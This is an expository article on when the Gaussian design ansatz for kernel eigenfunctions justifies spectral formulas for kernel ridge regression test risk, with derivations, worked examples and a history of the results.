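# The Gaussian design ansatz for kernel eigenfunctions, and when it justifies predictions of test risk

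## Kernel eigenfunctions and the assumption that they behave like Gaussian variables

Kernel ridge regression (KRR) estimates a function from noisy examples by combining a least-squares fit with a penalty on complicated functions. Unlike most flexible learning methods, it has an exact one-line solution, which makes it a natural place to try to predict how well a method will do on new data before running it. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) link a surge of attention to KRR with the finding that infinitely wide neural networks are equivalent to it.

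Theorists who derive formulas for test risk usually describe the data through the kernel's eigenfunctions and treat the values of those functions at random inputs as independent Gaussian variables. This assumption is called the Gaussian design ansatz. (An ansatz is a form assumed to make a calculation possible, in the hope of justifying it later.) The Gaussian assumption is literally false for almost every kernel in use, but the resulting predictions of test risk are often accurate.

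### Kernel ridge regression as linear regression

Suppose that n training examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) come independently from some distribution. A kernel K(x,x') is a symmetric function that scores how similar two inputs are, with the condition that a matrix of such scores never has a negative eigenvalue. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x−x'‖²/2s²), where s is the width. Every kernel brings with it a space of functions and a norm ‖f‖ on that space, and KRR picks the function that minimizes

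Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)² + δ‖f‖².

The number δ ≥ 0 is the ridge. The minimizer is

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K_n + δI)⁻¹ y,

where K_n is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and y lists the labels. As δ shrinks to zero the fitted function passes through every training label, noise included. This limit is called ridgeless regression. The test risk is the average of (f̂(x) − y)² over fresh examples, and the expected test risk averages that again over training sets.

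The eigenfunctions come from combining the kernel with the distribution of the inputs. A function φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if averaging K(x,x')φ(x') over random x' gives back λφ(x). Mercer's theorem then splits the kernel into a sum,

K(x,x') = Σ λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x'),

in which the eigenfunctions are orthonormal: the average of φ_i(x)φ_j(x) over the data is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The same kernel has different eigenfunctions on different data. When the inputs are M equally likely points, finding the eigenfunctions amounts to diagonalizing the M × M matrix of kernel values. For inputs uniform on a sphere and a kernel that ignores rotations, they are the spherical harmonics, and on the hypercube {−1,1}^d they can be taken to be the parities, which are products of some of the coordinates.

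With this decomposition KRR becomes an ordinary linear method. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, collect the scaled eigenfunctions into a feature vector

ψ(x) = (√λ_1 φ_1(x), √λ_2 φ_2(x), …),

which may be infinitely long. The kernel is then the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(x'), the fitted function is f̂(x) = ⟨ŵ, ψ(x)⟩ for some weight vector ŵ, and the penalty is δ times the squared length of that vector. KRR is therefore linear ridge regression on ψ(x), however curved f̂ looks as a function of x.

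It helps to see exactly where the distribution of ψ(x) enters the risk. Write the true function as f*(x) = Σ v_i φ_i(x), the fitted one as f̂(x) = Σ v̂_i φ_i(x), and the noise variance as σ². Because the eigenfunctions are orthonormal, the test risk for a given training set is exactly Σ (v_i − v̂_i)² + σ². Averaging over the test point therefore requires no assumption beyond orthonormality. The difficulty is all in the training set. Let Φ be the matrix with entries Φ_ij = φ_i(x_j), one row per eigenfunction and one column per training input, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Without noise, the fitted coefficients are

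v̂ = ΛΦ(ΦᵀΛΦ + δI)⁻¹Φᵀv.

The inverse causes the difficulty because its average depends on the whole joint distribution of the eigenfunction values, while orthonormality fixes only their second moments.

### The two halves of the ansatz

Zhou and colleagues' ansatz assumes that either ψ(x) is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance diag(λ_1, λ_2, …), or replacing ψ(x) with such a vector does not change the expected test risk. The second condition is called Gaussian universality, and the replacement vector is called the Gaussian surrogate. Because the surrogate is Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, its coordinates are independent. Independence is a much stronger assumption than it may seem, because the actual eigenfunctions are only uncorrelated.

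The surrogate has the same uncentred second moment as ψ(x), meaning the average of ψ_i(x)ψ_j(x) with no mean subtracted, but its mean and covariance can differ. This happens when a constant is an eigenfunction, as is often the case. If φ_0(x) = 1 for every x, its mean is 1 and its variance is 0, while the Gaussian variable that replaces it has mean 0 and variance 1. Other papers avoid this mismatch. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) assumes that every eigenfunction has mean zero, and *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (2022) uses a Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance as the eigenfunctions. When a constant is an eigenfunction, all the others have mean zero by orthogonality, so the versions differ in only one coordinate, but otherwise they can differ in many.

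"Universality" also has more than one meaning. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) distinguishes universality of the fitted parameters, of the model's outputs on new inputs, and of performance. For squared loss, universality of performance can hold even when universality of outputs fails. The Gaussian design ansatz requires only universality of performance, and only for KRR's test risk, so a histogram showing non-Gaussian predictions would not refute it.

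### Why the first half fails: the circle

Let the input be an angle θ, uniform on the circle, and let the kernel depend only on the difference between two angles. The eigenfunctions are then the constant 1 and the pairs √2 cos kθ and √2 sin kθ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with both members of a pair sharing an eigenvalue. Take the first pair,

φ_1 = √2 cos θ and φ_2 = √2 sin θ.

φ_1 and φ_2 each have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so their second moments match those of two independent standard Gaussians. But φ_1² + φ_2² = 2 for every θ, while the same sum for a Gaussian pair has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Gaussian sum is below 1 about 39% of the time and above 4 about 14% of the time. A single eigenfunction is not Gaussian either, since √2 cos θ always lies between −1.41 and 1.41, while a standard Gaussian falls outside that interval with probability 0.16.

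The first two values determine all the others, so the higher frequencies add no randomness. For example, √2 cos 2θ equals (φ_1² − φ_2²)/√2, and √2 sin 2θ equals √2 φ_1φ_2. The feature vector may have infinitely many coordinates, but it only traces a closed curve as θ varies. The surrogate's coordinates are instead all independent random variables.

The assumption also fails on the hypercube, where each parity takes only the values 1 and −1, and the parity of the first two coordinates is the product of their separate parities. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution of Φ is "highly structured" before they replace its entries with independent standard Gaussians. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) write that the conditions under which the standard risk formula is exact, which include independent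 Gaussian eigenfunctions (or nearly Gaussian ones), "emphatically do not apply to any realistic instance of KRR". They use the formula anyway because it predicts well.

Whether the ansatz is justified therefore depends entirely on its second half, which nothing guarantees in advance. The kernel K(θ,θ') = 2 cos(θ−θ') on the circle gives a small example of how it can fail. Its only eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues are φ_1 and φ_2, each with eigenvalue 1. Suppose the target is φ_1, without noise, and we train on a single example. With ridge δ = 2, the expected test risk is exactly 0.625. Replacing φ_1 and φ_2 with two independent Gaussians raises it by some 12%, to about 0.702. With no ridge, the true eigenfunctions and the Gaussians both give exactly 0.5.

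The two versions agree because ridgeless regression on one example uses only the direction of the feature vector, which has the same distribution in both. A positive ridge makes the length matter too. On the circle the length is fixed, because ‖ψ(x)‖² = K(x,x), while the surrogate's length varies from draw to draw. The surrogate's squared length has variance 2Σλ_i², which is small next to the squared mean (Σλ_i)² when many eigenvalues are of similar size. So this error should shrink for kernels that spread their weight over many eigenfunctions, although other errors may remain.

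Dependence between features is the harder problem. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) considers two assumptions, one that allows features to depend on each other and one that requires them to be independent. It cautions that dependent and independent features can affect the test error in qualitatively different ways.

### Gaussian features and Gaussian inputs

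The ansatz differs from the assumption that the data are Gaussian. The two coincide for the linear kernel K(x,x') = xᵀx', where ψ(x) is x in rotated coordinates, so Gaussian inputs give Gaussian features and the first half of the ansatz is true. For nonlinear kernels, Gaussian inputs generally do not give Gaussian features.

Karkada and colleagues consider the simplest example, a one-dimensional Gaussian input with variance γ and a Gaussian kernel of width s. One feature map for this kernel has the components 1, x/s, x²/(√2s²) and so on, all multiplied by exp(−x²/2s²). If the kernel is wide compared with the data, the exponential factor is close to 1 and each component is much larger than the next. The first eigenfunction is then nearly the constant 1, because the mean of the features is not subtracted before finding the main directions of variation. The second is nearly x/√γ, with eigenvalue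 about γ/s². The third involves x², which is not orthogonal to the constant, and subtracting the overlap gives approximately (x²/γ − 1)/√2, with eigenvalue about γ²/s⁴. These are the Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution.

When γ = 1, the degree-one eigenfunction is x, which is Gaussian. The degree-two eigenfunction is (x² − 1)/√2, which never falls below −0.71, whereas a standard Gaussian falls below that value 24% of the time. So even Gaussian inputs can produce a feature that is skewed and completely determined by another feature.

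Karkada and colleagues rely on both assumptions. To find the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions without diagonalizing a large kernel matrix, they treat image data as Gaussian in the input space. To predict test risk from those eigenvalues, they assume Gaussian universality in the feature space. They list the two assumptions separately and consider the one about inputs stronger, more naive and more surprising when it works. If their predictions failed on some dataset, either assumption could be the cause, so the failure would not by itself count against the Gaussian design ansatz.

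### Why anyone wants the replacement

The attraction of Gaussian features is that random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, can solve the problem they pose. The key object is the covariance matrix that one estimates from the n training feature vectors. For any features at all, this matrix has the form

√Λ (ΦΦᵀ/n) √Λ.

The outer factors contain everything specific to the kernel and the data, and the middle factor contains the randomness of the sample. When the entries of Φ are independent standard Gaussians, the middle factor is a white Wishart matrix, which is well understood. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* describes the estimated covariance in this case as the true covariance multiplied by noise. As the matrices grow, the inverses that appear in the test risk converge to values that do not depend on the particular sample, which gives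 a closed formula for the risk.

For the real eigenfunctions of the circle, the middle factor is built from averages of cos mθ_j and sin mθ_j over the training angles. Products of cosines are sums of cosines, so the same few averages appear in many entries, which does not happen in a Wishart matrix.

The replacement also let theorists use existing results. *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* points out that KRR with independent Gaussian features is a linear regression model that several groups had already solved, and that earlier work using methods from statistical physics, going back to 1999, relied on the equivalence implicitly and without proof. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (2022) describes the Gaussian model as a proxy for KRR that others had justified by conjecture or physical heuristics, and proves that the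 two have the same limiting test error in one high-dimensional setting.

Simon and colleagues compare the substitution to the central limit theorem, which gives some hope that it is harmless. Many properties of large random matrices depend only on the first two moments of the entries, so for those properties one can study the Gaussian case instead. But the classic results of this type concern entries that are independent or close to it, and the entries in a column of Φ all come from one input. In 2021 Simon and colleagues wrote that no satisfying explanation of the ansatz's success had yet emerged. They did observe that their derivation uses only two properties of the ansatz, that the distribution is symmetric and that certain averages barely fluctuate. Later proofs have built on the second property. *Learning between the peaks* (2026), for example, derives its risk predictions from conditions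 on how tightly certain combinations of the eigenfunctions concentrate around their averages, without requiring the eigenfunctions to be Gaussian.

Researchers also differ on how close the two risks must be. The strict claim is that they become equal in some limit. In *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications*, Gavrilopoulos, Lecué and Shang (2024) call the property counter-intuitive and prove a one-sided version for a class of polynomial kernels, namely that KRR's error shrinks at least as fast as the Gaussian rate, up to a constant factor. That is useful for showing that KRR learns, but a constant factor is too loose to predict whether test error will be 0.12 or 0.2. The evidence therefore has to show for which kernels, input distributions and sample sizes the real matrix Φ gives the same expected test risk as a matrix of independent Gaussians, and how large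 the error is when it does not.

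## How Gaussian features lead to a formula for the test risk

The spectral risk formula predicts the expected test risk of KRR from the sample size n, the ridge δ, the eigenvalues λ_i, the target's coefficients v_i and the noise variance σ². Using it begins with finding the positive number κ that solves

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n.

The left-hand side falls steadily as κ grows, so only one value fits. Theorists call κ the effective regularization. It fixes a number between 0 and 1 for each eigenfunction, the learnability

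L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

and a single number for the whole problem, the overfitting coefficient

E = n/(n − Σ L_i²).

The predicted test risk is then

R = E · (Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²).

These equations don't depend on the shape of the eigenfunctions. They give the same prediction for two problems with the same eigenvalues, coefficients and noise, even if the eigenfunctions are waves on a circle in one and independent Gaussian variables in the other. The derivation shows where the dependence on shape disappears.

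### Leaving one sample out

Write ψ_j for the feature vector ψ(x_j) of the j-th training input. Since KRR is linear ridge regression on these vectors, the randomness of the training inputs enters through one matrix,

G = (Σ_j ψ_jψ_jᵀ + δI)⁻¹.

Let w* be the weight vector of the true function, with entries v_i/√λ_i. Without noise, the fitted weights differ from w* by exactly δGw*, so the average of G determines what KRR learns on average.

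Now remove sample j from the sum and call the resulting inverse G₋ⱼ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for updating an inverse, relates the two matrices:

Gψ_j = G₋ⱼψ_j/(1 + q_j), where q_j = ψ_jᵀG₋ⱼψ_j.

Multiplying G by its own inverse must give the identity, so

I = δG + Σ_j G₋ⱼψ_jψ_jᵀ/(1 + q_j).

This equation is exact for any features. It is hard to average because ψ_j appears both in the numerator and, through q_j, in the denominator. It helps that G₋ⱼ does not depend on x_j, so x_j acts as a fresh input.

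The Gaussian assumption matters most in this step. For a fixed matrix A and a Gaussian ψ(x) with covariance Λ, the number ψ(x)ᵀAψ(x) has mean tr(ΛA) and variance 2 tr((ΛA)²). It is a weighted sum of many independent squares, so if no small group of terms dominates, its value is nearly the same for every new x. The formula for the mean holds for any eigenfunctions because they are orthonormal, but the small variance comes from the Gaussian assumption. Because the variance is small, we can replace every q_j with one constant t, the average of tr(ΛG).

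Using G in that trace instead of G₋ⱼ is harmless when δ is not too small, because removing one sample changes the trace by less than λ_1/δ whatever the features are. With a constant denominator, the rest is bookkeeping. The average of ψ_jψ_jᵀ is Λ, so the average of G is approximately a diagonal matrix with entries

1/(δ + nλ_i/(1 + t)).

Define κ = δ(1 + t)/n. The entries become κ/(δ(λ_i + κ)), and the average fitted coefficient is

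v_i · (1 − κ/(λ_i + κ)) = L_i v_i.

KRR therefore recovers, on average, a fraction L_i of the i-th coefficient. The value of κ follows from consistency, because the trace t is the sum of λ_i times these entries, which equals (κ/δ) Σ L_i. Substituting this into the definition of κ gives nκ = δ + κ Σ L_i, and dividing by κ gives the equation at the start of the section.

With unlimited data and a penalty of κ per sample, ridge regression would multiply each coefficient by λ_i/(λ_i + κ). On average, a sample of size n acts like unlimited data with a stronger penalty, because κ always exceeds the nominal penalty per sample, δ/n. Even at zero ridge, κ is positive if the kernel has more than n nonzero eigenvalues.

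### From the average fit to the risk

The test risk depends on the average fit and on how much the fitted coefficients vary from one training set to the next. Leaving out one eigenfunction, instead of one sample, gives the size of this variation.

Let φ_i now stand for the list of values of the i-th eigenfunction at the n training inputs. Let M be the matrix K_n + δI with the contribution λ_iφ_iφ_iᵀ taken out, and let y′ be the labels with v_iφ_i taken out. The same Sherman–Morrison rule gives, exactly,

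v̂_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i) · (v_i + u_i),

with κ_i = 1/(φ_iᵀM⁻¹φ_i) and u_i = κ_i φ_iᵀM⁻¹y′. Each coefficient is thus a shrunken version of one contaminated measurement, v_i + u_i.

The derivation uses the Gaussian assumption a second time here, in a stronger form. If the eigenfunctions are independent of each other, φ_i is independent of M and y′. Then κ_i is close to 1/tr(M⁻¹), which barely depends on i and equals κ in the limit, and the contamination u_i has mean zero. This independence fails badly on the circle.

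The size of u_i depends on the training residuals. By the leave-one-sample rule, the residual at x_j equals the error that KRR would make at x_j without having trained on it, divided by 1 + q_j. Treating q_j as constant again gives

training risk ≈ (δ/(nκ))² · test risk.

It follows that u_i has variance R/n, apart from a contribution of mode i itself that hardly matters once the modes are summed. The average squared error in coefficient i is then (1 − L_i)²v_i² + L_i²R/n. Adding up the modes and the test noise gives an equation with the risk on both sides:

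R = Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ² + R · Σ L_i²/n.

Solving for R gives the formula, in which E is a feedback factor. Whatever KRR fails to predict adds error to its estimates of the coefficients it does fit, which raises the risk further. A target component with learnability near zero has the same effect as label noise of equal variance.

Deriving E does not require the eigenfunctions to be independent. Suppose we add sΛ, where s is a small number, to the matrix inside the inverse that defines G. The derivative of G with respect to s at s = 0 is −GΛG, and without noise the risk depends on the training set only through GΛG. Repeating the leave-one-sample calculation with s included and then differentiating gives the same E. This derivation only requires ψ(x)ᵀAψ(x) to be nearly constant for matrices A built from the other samples. Current proofs still begin by leaving one sample out. For example,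 *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) defines its central constant as the expected trace after one sample is removed.

### Learnability is conserved

One part of the formula holds without any assumption about the features. For a given training set, KRR recovers some fraction of each eigenfunction when that eigenfunction is the target. Simon and colleagues proved that these fractions sum to exactly n at zero ridge and to less than n at any positive ridge. The sum equals the trace of K_n(K_n + δI)⁻¹, whose n eigenvalues have the form μ/(μ + δ), where μ is an eigenvalue of K_n. Each is 1 when δ = 0 and below 1 when δ > 0.

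The formula satisfies this law, since the equation for κ gives Σ L_i = n − δ/κ. At zero ridge, the formula therefore gives the correct total learnability, n, and can only be wrong about how that total is divided among the eigenfunctions.

Simon and colleagues describe this division of learnability as a competition among eigenfunctions. Raising one eigenvalue increases the learnability of its own eigenfunction and can only lower that of the others. A new training example adds at most one unit of total learnability. Under the formula, each eigenfunction's share of that gain is proportional to L_i(1 − L_i), so those with L_i closest to 1/2 gain the most.

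The law also gives a short proof that some targets are hard to learn. Take inputs uniform on the hypercube {−1,1}^d with d odd, and a rotation-invariant kernel such as that of an infinitely wide, fully connected neural network. Of the 2^(d−1) parities of an odd number of coordinates, the parity of all d coordinates has the lowest learnability. By the law, its learnability is therefore at most n/2^(d−1), and Simon and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With d = 21, KRR needs more than half a million examples to reduce the risk to 0.25.

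### Worked example: 200 equal eigenvalues

Suppose that a kernel has 200 eigenvalues equal to 1 and no others. Let n = 100, with no ridge, Σ v_i² = 1 and σ² = 0.1. The equation for κ reads 200/(1 + κ) = 100, so κ = 1 and every L_i is 1/2. Then Σ L_i² = 50, and E_0, the overfitting coefficient at zero ridge, is 100/(100 − 50) = 2. The predicted risk is

2 · (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.70.

For Gaussian features, the test risk in this case can be computed exactly. Ridgeless regression projects the true weights onto the space spanned by 100 random directions out of 200, which loses exactly half of their squared length on average. Fitting the label noise adds 0.1 · 100/99, and the noise in the test label adds 0.1. The total test risk is 0.5 + 0.101 + 0.1 ≈ 0.701.

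The agreement is closer than the derivation might suggest. In this example, ψ(x)ᵀG₋ⱼψ(x) is proportional to a sum of 101 squared Gaussians, and its standard deviation is 14% of its mean. It is therefore not very close to constant, but deviations above and below the mean largely cancel across the 100 training points.

They would not cancel if the fluctuations were much larger. Suppose the 200 eigenvalues are still equal, but a coin toss decides, for each input, whether the feature vector is zero or √2 times a Gaussian vector. The eigenfunctions still have unit size and are uncorrelated, so the formula still gives 0.70. However, half of the training inputs now carry no information about the target, and the true expected risk is about 0.87. Statisticians call features elliptical when they are a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale. *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*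 (2026) points out that ψᵀAψ concentrates when the features are a linear transformation of independent coordinates, but not for elliptical designs.

A ridge changes the numbers only modestly here. The best ridge, δ = 20, raises κ to about 1.35, lowers E to about 1.57 and gives a predicted risk of 0.674.

### Worked example: power-law eigenvalues

Now let λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1 and no ridge. Each learnability is L_i = 1/(1 + κi^α). When n is large, κ is small and the sums are close to integrals. With x = κ^(1/α) i and L(x) = 1/(1 + x^α), integration by parts gives

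∫ L dx = α ∫ L(1 − L) dx,

and therefore ∫ L² dx = (1 − 1/α) ∫ L dx. Since the learnabilities sum to n, their squares sum to about (1 − 1/α)n. The overfitting coefficient is then

E_0 → n/(n − (1 − 1/α)n) = α.

For α = 2 the sums have closed forms, and E_0 is 4n/(2n + 1) to very high accuracy, which is 1.90 at n = 10 and 1.99 at n = 100. With such a kernel, label noise of variance σ² adds about 2σ² to the risk no matter how much data there is, a pattern known as tempered overfitting.

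In this example, KRR also moves gradually from learned to unlearned eigenfunctions. With α = 2 and n = 100, the first 63 eigenfunctions have learnability above one half. About 36 of the 100 units of total learnability belong to eigenfunctions beyond the hundredth, and the two-hundredth still has a learnability of 0.09.

### Several fields, one set of equations

The formula has been derived several times, under different names and with different justifications. According to Simon and colleagues, Sollich derived the full version first. In *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (2001), Sollich studied a Bayesian method that makes the same predictions as KRR. The "Gaussian" in the method's name refers to the assumed distribution of the unknown function, not to the distribution of the eigenfunctions at random inputs.

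Sollich asked how the error changes when one training example is added. The change is a ratio, and Sollich averaged its numerator and denominator separately, treated n as continuous and solved the resulting differential equation. Averaging them separately amounts to treating ψᵀAψ as constant, although Sollich did not present this step as an assumption about Gaussian eigenfunctions. A separate calculation showed that the result becomes exact for inputs on the hypercube as the dimension d goes to infinity, with n proportional to the number of parities of a given size.

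*Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, by Sollich and Halees, studies the case in which the assumed distribution of functions is the true one. The risk, including test noise, is then nκ. The paper also connects the approximation to the error bar that Gaussian process regression attaches to each prediction. The square of the error bar at x is δψ(x)ᵀGψ(x), so the main Gaussian step amounts to assuming that the error bars have the same width at every input.

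Malzahn and Opper had reached the same equation by another method for the case where the average error does not depend on the input. In Sollich and Halees's simulations, the approximation was indeed better for uniform inputs than for one-dimensional Gaussian inputs, which leave sparsely sampled regions in the tails. The simulations are more than two decades old, but Karkada and colleagues still used the same equations in 2025.

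Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, instead used the replica method from statistical physics, which computes the average of a logarithm over random training sets by averaging products of identical copies of the system and then letting the number of copies go to zero. The method is not rigorous, but it often gives correct answers. Canatar and colleagues took the number of samples to infinity, with the eigenvalues scaling with it in a way that depends on the kernel and data. Simon and colleagues say this work implicitly assumes Gaussian features.

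In *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020) explicitly assumed that the observations can be treated as Gaussian when computing the mean and variance of the KRR predictor, and used random matrix theory to derive the rest. They call κ the signal capture threshold, because KRR captures the components of the target whose eigenvalues lie well above it. They write E as n times the derivative of κ with respect to δ, which gives the same value.

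Jacot and colleagues also found a way to use the formula without knowing the eigenvalues. The threshold κ is close to 1/tr((K_n + δI)⁻¹), which anyone can compute from the training inputs. Combining this with the relation between training and test risk gives an estimate of the test risk from the training set alone:

n · yᵀ(K_n + δI)⁻²y / (tr((K_n + δI)⁻¹))².

Simon and colleagues also started from Gaussian features, but left out one mode at a time, much as above. They then used the conservation law to determine κ, so they needed neither replicas nor random matrix theory.

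Meanwhile, statisticians were studying linear ridge regression with many features. Hastie, Montanari and others rigorously derived equivalent equations for feature vectors that are Gaussian or close to it. Simon and colleagues observe that the two groups worked largely unaware of each other. The statisticians assumed the condition on the features as part of their problem, whereas the kernel theorists used it to approximate a problem in which it is false. *Learning between the peaks* credits Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) with a rigorous version of the equations under abstract conditions that do not require Gaussian features.

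The derivations disagree about the variance of a single fitted coefficient. Jacot and colleagues include a term that Simon and colleagues omit, and Simon and colleagues argue that their own expression is correct. The example with 200 equal eigenvalues can settle this for Gaussian features. If the target is one eigenfunction and there is no noise, the fitted coefficient follows a beta distribution with variance 0.00248. The expression with the extra term gives 0.0025, and the one without it gives 0.00125. The disagreement does not affect the test risk to leading order, because the difference is negligible once all the modes are summed.

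### Approximate even for Gaussian features

Even if the features are Gaussian, the formula is only approximate for a finite sample. Zhou and colleagues list three meanings of the "≈" in it: equality in a suitable limit, an error bound that shrinks as n grows, and close agreement in numerical experiments.

Karkada and colleagues describe the limit as one in which n and the number of eigenvalues in any given range grow in proportion. The example with equal eigenvalues satisfies this if the number of eigenvalues, 200 there, grows in proportion to n. If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, however, only a few lie near κ, no matter how large n is. At zero ridge, a few terms then dominate ψᵀAψ, so it keeps fluctuating, and the formula does not become exact even for Gaussian features.

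Under their Gaussian assumption, Jacot and colleagues proved that for finite n the relative error in the predicted risk is at most a constant over n plus a polynomial in √n · Σλ_i/δ with no constant term. The bound is therefore of little use unless δ is much larger than √n · Σλ_i. With a ridge that large, the relative difference between κ and δ/n is less than 1/√n, so the finite sample hardly affects the effective regularization. At zero ridge, the case that matters most for overfitting, the bound is infinite.

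Varying n in the first worked example shows how large the formula's error can be at zero ridge. For Gaussian features the exact risk is 1 − n/200 + 0.1 · 199/(199 − n), while the formula gives 1 − n/200 + 0.1 · 200/(200 − n).

| Training examples | Formula | Exact risk, Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.883 | 0.884 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| 150 | 0.650 | 0.656 |
| 180 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 190 | 2.05 | 2.26 |
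| 198 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

The formula correctly predicts that the risk rises steeply as n approaches the number of features. But it is 9% too low at n = 190 and half the true value at n = 198, and at n = 199 it gives about 20 while the exact risk is infinite. These errors arise because, when n is this close to the number of features, ψᵀG₋ⱼψ depends on only a few leftover directions and varies too much to be treated as constant.

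The formula is also inaccurate for very small samples. In the earlier example of a single training point on the circle with δ = 2, the true risk was 0.625 and the risk with Gaussian features was 0.702. The formula gives κ ≈ 3.56 and a risk of 0.674, which matches neither. Its prediction is closer to the true risk than the Gaussian risk is, because the formula's error partly cancels the error from replacing the real features with Gaussian ones. Comparing the formula with an experiment therefore tests two approximations at once. Testing Gaussian universality by itself requires running KRR on both the real features and Gaussian features with the same eigenvalues, at the same n.

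## Proofs without Gaussian features: which quantities must concentrate

The derivation of the spectral risk formula uses Gaussian features mainly to keep the quadratic form ψ(x)ᵀAψ(x), where x is a fresh input and the matrix A depends only on the other samples, close to its mean. If some other property of the features does the same, the derivation works without the Gaussian assumption. Early proofs needed features made from independent variables, while later ones need only conditions that some nonlinear kernels satisfy.

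### Features made from independent variables

Suppose that the eigenfunction values φ_1(x), φ_2(x), … are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, but not Gaussian. The feature vector is then a linear map of independent variables. The linear kernel xᵀx' on the hypercube is an example, since its eigenfunctions are the coordinates of x, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal chance. For a symmetric matrix A, let B be the matrix with entries √λ_i A_ij √λ_j. Then ψᵀAψ = Σ B_ij φ_i φ_j, and its variance is

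2 Σ B_ij² + Σ (h_i − 3) B_ii²,

where h_i is the average of φ_i(x)⁴. The first term is the variance that Gaussian features would give. The second vanishes for Gaussians, because their fourth moment is 3. Other distributions therefore change the variance only through their fourth moments, and by at most a constant factor if those moments are bounded. On the hypercube h_i = 1, so ψᵀAψ fluctuates less than it would with Gaussian features.

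*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) begins its history of exact risk formulas with a 2016 result by Dicker for Gaussian features of equal variance, which later papers extended to unequal variances and general targets. These papers let n and the number of features grow in proportion. In the same limit, *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (El Karoui, 2013) analyses regression with other convex losses and assumes that the entries are independent but not that they are Gaussian.

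Independence of the eigenfunctions is too strong an assumption for most kernels. On the circle, one eigenfunction is a constant multiple of the product of two others, and the same happens for any kernel whose eigenfunctions include both low-degree and high-degree polynomials.

### Dimension-free bounds

The proportional limit has two drawbacks even when the features are independent. Given 1,000 samples and 50 features, we can't tell whether 50 is a constant, a fixed fraction of the sample size n, or something like n^(2/3). The error bounds were also additive, so a guarantee that the predicted risk is within 0.01 of the true risk is useless when the risk above the noise level is 0.001.

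*Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) removed both drawbacks. It fixes the distribution of the feature vector, which may be infinitely long, and lets only n grow. Its bounds are relative, so they remain informative when the risk is close to the noise level.

They allow two kinds of features. The whitened features, which are the eigenfunction values φ_i(x) in the present notation, may be independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Or they may depend on each other, provided that every convex function of them that changes no faster than its argument stays close to its mean, with Gaussian-type tails. Vectors with a strongly log-concave density have this property. Cheng and Montanari use either assumption only to obtain the Hanson–Wright inequality,

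P(|ψᵀAψ − tr(ΛA)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c · min(t²/‖B‖_F², t/‖B‖)),

where ‖B‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of B, ‖B‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of B, and c is a constant. For Gaussian features the standard deviation of ψᵀAψ is √2 ‖B‖_F. The inequality therefore guarantees fluctuations of the same order as the Gaussian ones.

The risk above the noise level is the sum of the variance, which comes from label noise, and the bias, which remains without noise. Cheng and Montanari proved that for nearly every training set the formula approximates both with a relative error of about 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias, up to logarithmic factors. The result requires a moderate ridge and eigenvalues that do not fall too abruptly.

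The theorem for the bias also requires the target to have finite Σ v_i²/λ_i². A function belongs to the kernel's function space if Σ v_i²/λ_i is finite, so the theorem covers only the smoother members of that space. With λ_i = i^(−2), for example, the coefficients v_i must fall faster than about i^(−2.5), while membership requires only i^(−1.5). Cheng and Montanari suspected that this condition came from their proof technique, and the later work confirmed it. Cheng and Montanari left open what happens when the Hanson–Wright inequality fails, as it does for most nonlinear kernels.

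Concentration can fail even when the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. For example, take 100 independent standard Gaussian inputs and use as features the 4,950 products x_i x_j with i < j, all with eigenvalue 1. The squared length of the feature vector has mean 4,950. Its standard deviation would be about 99 for independent Gaussian features, but it is about 1,407 for the products, because an input vector with a slightly larger norm makes nearly all of them larger in magnitude at once.

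### The two conditions of Misiakiewicz and Saeed

Misiakiewicz and Saeed handle such kernels by cutting the list of eigenfunctions at some position m, which they may choose differently for each n. The first m eigenfunctions must satisfy a weakened Hanson–Wright inequality. The remaining ones, the tail, may be very far from Gaussian, provided that together they act like a ridge. The position of the cut has to make the number

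r = (δ + Σ_{i>m} λ_i)/λ_{m+1}

at least 2n. When the ridge is zero, r measures how many eigenfunctions share the weight of the tail.

**The leading eigenfunctions.** Let ψ now stand for the first m features and Λ for their second-moment matrix. There must be constants c, C and β and a factor γ_1 such that, for every fixed vector a and every fixed matrix A without negative eigenvalues,

P(|aᵀψ| ≥ t (aᵀΛa)^(1/2)) ≤ C exp(−c t^(2/β)),

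P(|ψᵀAψ − tr(ΛA)| ≥ t γ_1 ‖B‖_F) ≤ C exp(−c t^(1/β)).

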